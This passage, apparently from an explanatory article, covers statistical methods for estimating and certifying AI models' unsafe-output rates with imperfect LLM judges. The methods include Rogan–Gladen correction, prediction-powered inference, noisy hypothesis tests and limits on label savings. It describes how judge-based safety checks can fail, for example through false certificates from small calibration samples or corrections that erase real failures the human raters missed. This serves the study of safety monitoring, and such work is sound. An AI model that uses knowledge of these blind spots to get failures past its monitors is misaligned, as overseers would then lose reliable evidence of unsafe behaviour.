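This gives 0.0425 / 0.85 = 5%. The judge flagged 450 of the 500 unsafe outputs, and its other 475 flags were false alarms, so the raw flag rate of 9.25% is nearly double the true failure rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls the formula the classic way to estimate prevalence when the measurements contain errors.

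Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied the formula to AI judges and added a confidence interval. They tested it on votes from Chatbot Arena by estimating how often each of six models wins. The raw estimates from their judge, GPT-4.1-mini, were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the bias close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

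The intervals are wide because the formula needs the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which developers have to estimate from a limited number of human labels. In the example, suppose people label 300 random outputs and find 15 unsafe. The corrected estimate of 5% then has a margin of error of about 3.0 points, even though the judge graded 10,000 outputs. Counting the unsafe outputs among the 300, without using the judge, would give a smaller margin of about 2.5 points.

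Most of the uncertainty comes from the false alarm rate, because when failures are rare, nearly every output is a safe one that the judge could wrongly flag. If the judge's specificity were 99% instead of 95%, the margin would fall to about 1.6 points.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected estimate is more precise than one from the human labels alone. Even with an unlimited number of judged outputs, a judge that correctly labels 90% of safe outputs and 90% of unsafe ones helps only if the failure rate is between about 17% and 83%. A judge that is right on less than about 85% of both never helps. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to help, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

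Developers can do better by also using the failure rate that people found in their own sample. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) starts from that rate and adjusts it:

estimate = human failure rate + weight × (flag rate on all outputs − flag rate on the human-labelled outputs)

Suppose people label 6% of their 300 outputs unsafe, and the judge flags 10.3% of those outputs but only 9.25% of all 10,000. The sample probably contained more unsafe outputs than usual, so PPI lowers the estimate. The best weight on the 1.05-point difference is about one half, which gives an estimate of 5.5%. The margin is then about 1.9 points, roughly what 500 human labels would give without the judge.

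### Certifying that a model is safe enough

Sometimes developers need to decide whether a model's failure rate is below a limit, rather than estimate the rate. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this, which assumes the model is over the limit unless there is strong enough evidence that it isn't. If a model is over the limit, the test is meant to have at most a 5% chance of wrongly certifying it as below it.

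The test first converts the limit on failures into a limit on flags:

flag limit = false alarm rate + (sensitivity − false alarm rate) × failure limit

It then subtracts a safety margin to account for random variation in the judge's flag rate and, more importantly, uncertainty about the judge's sensitivity and false alarm rate. The margin is therefore larger when there are few human labels.

For example, suppose the failure limit is 25%. People label 100 outputs and find 20 unsafe. The judge flags 18 of the 20 unsafe outputs (90%) and 8 of the 80 safe ones (10%), so the flag limit is 0.10 + (0.90 − 0.10) × 0.25 = 30%. The table shows what the model must achieve to pass if the judge grades another 10,000 outputs.

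| Test | Result needed to pass | Equivalent failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | At most 17 of 100 outputs unsafe | 17.9% |
| Judge with estimated error rates | Flag rate below 25.0% | 18.7% |
| Judge with exactly known error rates | Flag rate below 29.2% | 24.1% |

If the judge flags 23.6% of the 10,000 outputs, the model passes the test that uses the judge but fails the test based on human labels alone. Still, the judge helps only a little. It would help much more if the developers knew its error rates exactly. Feng and colleagues call this difference the *oracle gap*. They proved that estimating the error rates always reduces the test's power, meaning its chance of certifying a model that really is below the limit.

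The 5% guarantee is approximate because, under the theorem, the risk of a false certificate can exceed 5% by an amount that shrinks as the samples grow. Feng and colleagues warn that the approximation may be poor when the human-labelled sample is very small or failures are rare.

They also derived the condition for the judge to give more power than human labels alone:

(s − f)² > [L² × s(1 − s) / R + (1 − L)² × f(1 − f) / (1 − R)] / [R(1 − R)]

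Here, s is the judge's sensitivity, f its false alarm rate, L the failure limit and R the model's true failure rate. The condition is very hard to meet when failures are rare. For example, if a model fails 2% of the time and the limit is 5%, a judge that catches 90% of failures would need a false alarm rate below about 0.5% to beat the human labels.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets. On Jigsaw (online comments) and Hate Speech Offensive (tweets), they certified the error rates of small language models that classify text as toxic. On SafeRLHF, they certified how often the model Alpaca-7B gives unsafe answers. They repeated each test 1,000 times with new samples, and the rate of false certificates stayed at about the intended 5%. The judge-based test had more power than a test using human labels alone when the judge was good, but not when it was poor. PPI usually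 had more power than either, especially with poor judges, but it never matched the judge-based test run with exactly known judge error rates.

A small calibration sample can lead to a false certificate. In one case, a classifier was certified even though it was wrong on 41% of tweets and the limit was 30%. In a sample of 25 tweets, the judge happened to object to 9 of the classifier's 17 correct answers, for an estimated false alarm rate of 53%. That estimate put the flag limit at 67%, which the safety margin lowered to about 46%. The judge flagged 45% of the classifier's answers, so the classifier narrowly passed. The Rogan–Gladen formula would have given an impossible failure rate of about −17%, a clear sign that the estimated error rates were wrong.

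### Limiting the judge's possible error rates

Some of the same researchers later developed *constrained maximum likelihood estimation*, which they describe in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026). The method searches for the combination of failure rate, sensitivity and false alarm rate that makes all the observed human and judge labels most probable. It considers only error rates within a range that the human labels make plausible, normally a 75% credible interval. The range narrows as people label more outputs.

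On Jigsaw and SafeRLHF, the method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of PPI and similar methods. A version that groups the outputs by the judge's confidence and estimates error rates separately for each group reduced it by up to about 23% on Jigsaw and 30% on SafeRLHF. If the error is mostly random, a 9% reduction is equivalent to having about 10% more human labels, and a 30% reduction to having about 43% more. The gains were largest with few human labels.

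The drawback is that the estimate can be biased if the true error rates lie outside the permitted range, however many outputs the judge grades. Shen and colleagues show that when failures are rare, a mistake about the false alarm rate distorts the estimate far more than a mistake about sensitivity, 49 times as much at a failure rate of 2%. Their analysis covers fixed error rates, so it doesn't fully apply to the ranges they used in practice, which come from the same human labels as the estimate.

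### Why a judge can't replace most of the labels

These methods all try to get more from a fixed number of human labels, but the possible gain is limited. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) found that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased method can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of outputs.

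The proof has two steps. Dorner and colleagues first showed that the saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. The best possible method makes each true label worth as much as this many labels without a judge:

1 / (1 − ρ²)

They then proved that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 when the judge is no more accurate than the model, so the result can't exceed 2.

For example, suppose a model fails on 10 of 100 questions and a judge makes 10 mistakes when grading its answers. If the judge missed all 10 failures, it would be useless. In the best case, it catches all 10 failures and its mistakes are all false alarms, so it flags 20 answers and is right about half of them. Then ρ² is 0.44, and each true label is worth 1.8 true labels used without the judge. If failures become rarer and the judge still makes as many mistakes as there are failures, the best case approaches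 2 but never reaches it.

This limit is especially strict for safety. A model that gives safe answers 98% of the time counts as 98% accurate, so the limit applies to any judge that is wrong on 2% or more of its answers, even if the judge is a far more capable model. A judge that made half as many mistakes as the model could at best make each label as useful as four labels would be without the judge.

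The measured savings were smaller than the limit allows. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, each true label was worth less than two labels without a judge, and often much less, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the value came close to two for some models but never reached it. Using the judge's probability for each answer instead of a yes/no verdict increased the savings, but not beyond the limit for models stronger than the judge.

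Newer models haven't removed the problem. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 pairings of a judge and a model on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. It used the Rogan–Gladen approach, which can do worse than human labels alone. The judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only six pairings. The best result came when GPT-5.5 judged the small model Llama 3.1 8B, where each label was worth 1.45 labels without the judge. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, it was right 84% of the time, yet the developers would have needed four times as many labels as without it. On a test with images, no pairing reduced the number of labels needed.

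Dorner and colleagues point out that a judge can save more labels than this limit allows if checking an answer is much easier than producing it, as when the judge can run a program to see whether it works. The limit also applies to crowd workers whose labels replace experts' labels. If the crowd's majority vote is less accurate than the model, crowd labels can't replace more than half of the expert labels.

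### Reusing old labels

Since a judge saves so few labels on each model, developers may want to estimate its error rates once and reuse them for new models. Lee and colleagues argue that the Rogan–Gladen formula allows this even if the new model has a different failure rate. The formula needs only the judge's sensitivity and specificity to stay the same. PPI doesn't allow this because it carries over the difference between the failure rates measured by humans and by the judge, which usually changes with the model's failure rate.

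A judge's error rates may differ from one model to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied a judge, Mistral Large, that graded two models' answers to biology questions. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 for one model and only 1.09 for the other, where 1 is no better than guessing. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by this sum minus 1, so when the judge is weak, a small error in measuring its sensitivity or specificity becomes a large error in the estimate. In one comparison on biology questions, reusing the error rates reversed the result, and the confidence interval excluded the correct value. Fiedler recommends checking the judge separately on each model before sharing its error rates between them, which requires some of the work that sharing was meant to avoid.

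### How a correction can erase real failures

Flawed human labels can cause the same problem even if the judge is perfect. Suppose 100 of 1,000 calibration outputs are unsafe. The raters catch 80 of them and raise no false alarms, while the judge gets every output right.

Measured against the raters' labels, the judge has a sensitivity of 100% but seems to have a specificity of only 97.8%, because the 20 failures that the raters missed count as false alarms. A perfect chlamydia test measured against culture would seem less specific than it is for the same reason.

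The developers then use the judge on a new model with a true failure rate of 2%. The judge flags exactly 2% of its outputs, and the formula gives:

(0.02 + 0.978 − 1) / (1 + 0.978 − 1) = −0.002

The judge is expected to flag about 2.2% of safe outputs by mistake, but it flagged a smaller share than that in total. The formula therefore gives a negative failure rate, which is impossible, so the developers report zero and every flag is counted as a false alarm.

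The table shows the result for models with other failure rates. For the last column, the developers recalculate the judge's error rates for each new model, using a fresh sample of its outputs labeled by the same raters.

| True failure rate, and the judge's flag rate | Corrected with the old labels | Corrected with fresh labels |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.2% | 16.0% |
| 10% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 5% | 2.9% | 4.0% |
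| 2% | 0% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 0% | 0.8% |

The raw flag rate is right in every row, and the correction makes the estimate less accurate. With fresh labels, the corrected estimate equals the failure rate the raters would have reported. The correction removes exactly the failures that the judge caught and the raters missed. Using the old labels also means assuming that such failures are as common in the new model's outputs as in the old model's, so the safer the new model is, the larger the share of its failures the correction removes.

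The argument for reusing the error rates fails here because the judge's measured specificity depends on the failure rate, even though its true specificity is always 100%. At a failure rate of 10%, the raters miss 20 failures in 1,000 outputs, and the judge's measured specificity is 97.8%. At 2%, they miss only four, and it is 99.6%. Medical researchers see the same effect when they validate tests against an imperfect standard. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* shows that the gap between true and measured specificity widens steeply as the disease becomes more common.

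The other methods have the same weakness. PPI with the old labels and a weight of 1 would subtract the 2-point difference between the judge and the raters from the flag rate of 2%, which also gives zero. If the judge graded 10,000 of the new model's outputs, the noisy hypothesis test would nearly always certify that the model fails less than 1% of the time, because the judge would flag about 2% of them and the flag limit would be about 3.2%, or 2.3% after the safety margin. More calibration labels from the same raters would shrink the margin and let even worse models pass. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that any bias in the human labels carries over to the certificate.

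A worse judge that missed the same kinds of failure as the raters would have given a better estimate. It would have agreed with the raters perfectly, so its estimate would have needed no correction. It would have flagged 1.6% of the new model's outputs, which is much closer to the true rate of 2% than the estimate of zero obtained with the perfect judge.

Developers can reduce the damage with little extra work by labelling fresh outputs from each model and always reporting the raw flag rate beside the corrected one. If the corrected rate is zero and the flag rate is 2%, readers can see that the result depends entirely on whether those flags were false alarms. Fresh labels still leave out the failures that raters miss, so developers also need evidence about the raters' mistakes.

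### Reviewing agreements as well as disagreements

A second review by experts is one source of evidence. Developers often review only the cases where the judge and the raters disagree. For *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark of errors such as calling functions that don't exist, the researchers labelled 138 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. They then re-examined every disagreement and reported that the judge agreed with 94% of the resulting labels. As with discrepant analysis in chlamydia testing, this kind of review can raise the judge's agreement with the labels but not lower it.

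In the example of the perfect judge, reviewing the 20 disputed outputs would be enough to fix the correction. But developers can't know in advance that the judge is perfect, so the experts should also review a random sample of the agreements, as in chlamydia testing. Here the agreements are mainly the 900 outputs that both the judge and the raters called safe. The sampled outputs should be mixed in with the disputed ones, and the experts shouldn't see any earlier verdicts, because an expert who knows that the judge flagged an output may defer to the judge.

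The main drawback is the expert time required. If experts review 100 of the 900 outputs and find nothing unsafe, as many as 25 failures could remain among the 900, at the 95% confidence level. Reviewing 300 and finding nothing unsafe would lower that number to about seven. Expert review also can't find failures that both the judge and the experts miss, such as a security hole that takes hours of testing to discover.

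### Planting cases with known answers

Developers can measure the raters' mistakes directly by secretly adding outputs whose correct labels the developers know. They might insert security holes into working programs, or change a safe dose of medicine to a dangerous one, then check how many the raters catch.

If raters catch 160 of 200 planted failures, their sensitivity is 80%, plus or minus about 5.5 percentage points. Developers can then apply the Rogan–Gladen formula to the raters. If the raters find that 1.6% of the new model's outputs are unsafe and raise no false alarms, the true rate is 1.6% / 0.80 = 2%. By the same calculation on the old labels, about 20 of the 920 outputs the raters passed would be unsafe, as many as the judge flagged. Choi and colleagues also adapt their method to imperfect human labels. Latent class models can estimate the raters' error rates without planted cases,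 but they rely on assumptions about which errors are related.

Planted cases have to be as hard to spot as real failures, which is difficult to ensure. If raters catch 95% of the planted failures but only 80% of the real ones, the corrected rate would be 1.7% when the true rate is 2%. Developers also tend to plant the kinds of failure they already know about, so they learn nothing about other kinds. Planted cases take skill to make, and developers need new ones whenever raters start to recognise the old ones or a model might have trained on them.

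Measuring the raters' false alarms also requires planted safe outputs. These can be harder to make than unsafe ones, because adding a security hole to a program is easier than proving that it has none.

### Checking against later incidents

What happens after people use the outputs is the evidence that depends least on anyone's opinion. If outputs that only the judge flagged lead to confirmed harm more often than outputs that both the judge and the raters passed, the judge is detecting real failures that the raters miss.

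This takes a lot of data, because most unsafe outputs never cause a recorded incident. Suppose a model produces 100,000 outputs, 2% of them unsafe. A perfect judge flags those 2,000 outputs, and raters then review them and wrongly mark 400 as safe. If one unsafe output in 100 leads to a recorded incident, the developers can expect only four incidents among those 400. Those incidents may take months to appear, and the developers may have replaced the model by then.

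The people who investigate incidents shouldn't know the judge's verdicts. If they look harder at outputs the judge flagged, they will find more harm there even if the judge is no better than the raters.

Developers also can't observe the consequences of outputs they block, so if they block everything the judge flags, they can't use those consequences to check whether it was right. For mild harms, such as bad advice on fixing a bicycle, they could release a small random share of the flagged outputs and see what happens. They couldn't responsibly do that with instructions for making a poison, so for the most dangerous outputs they have to rely on expert review and planted cases.
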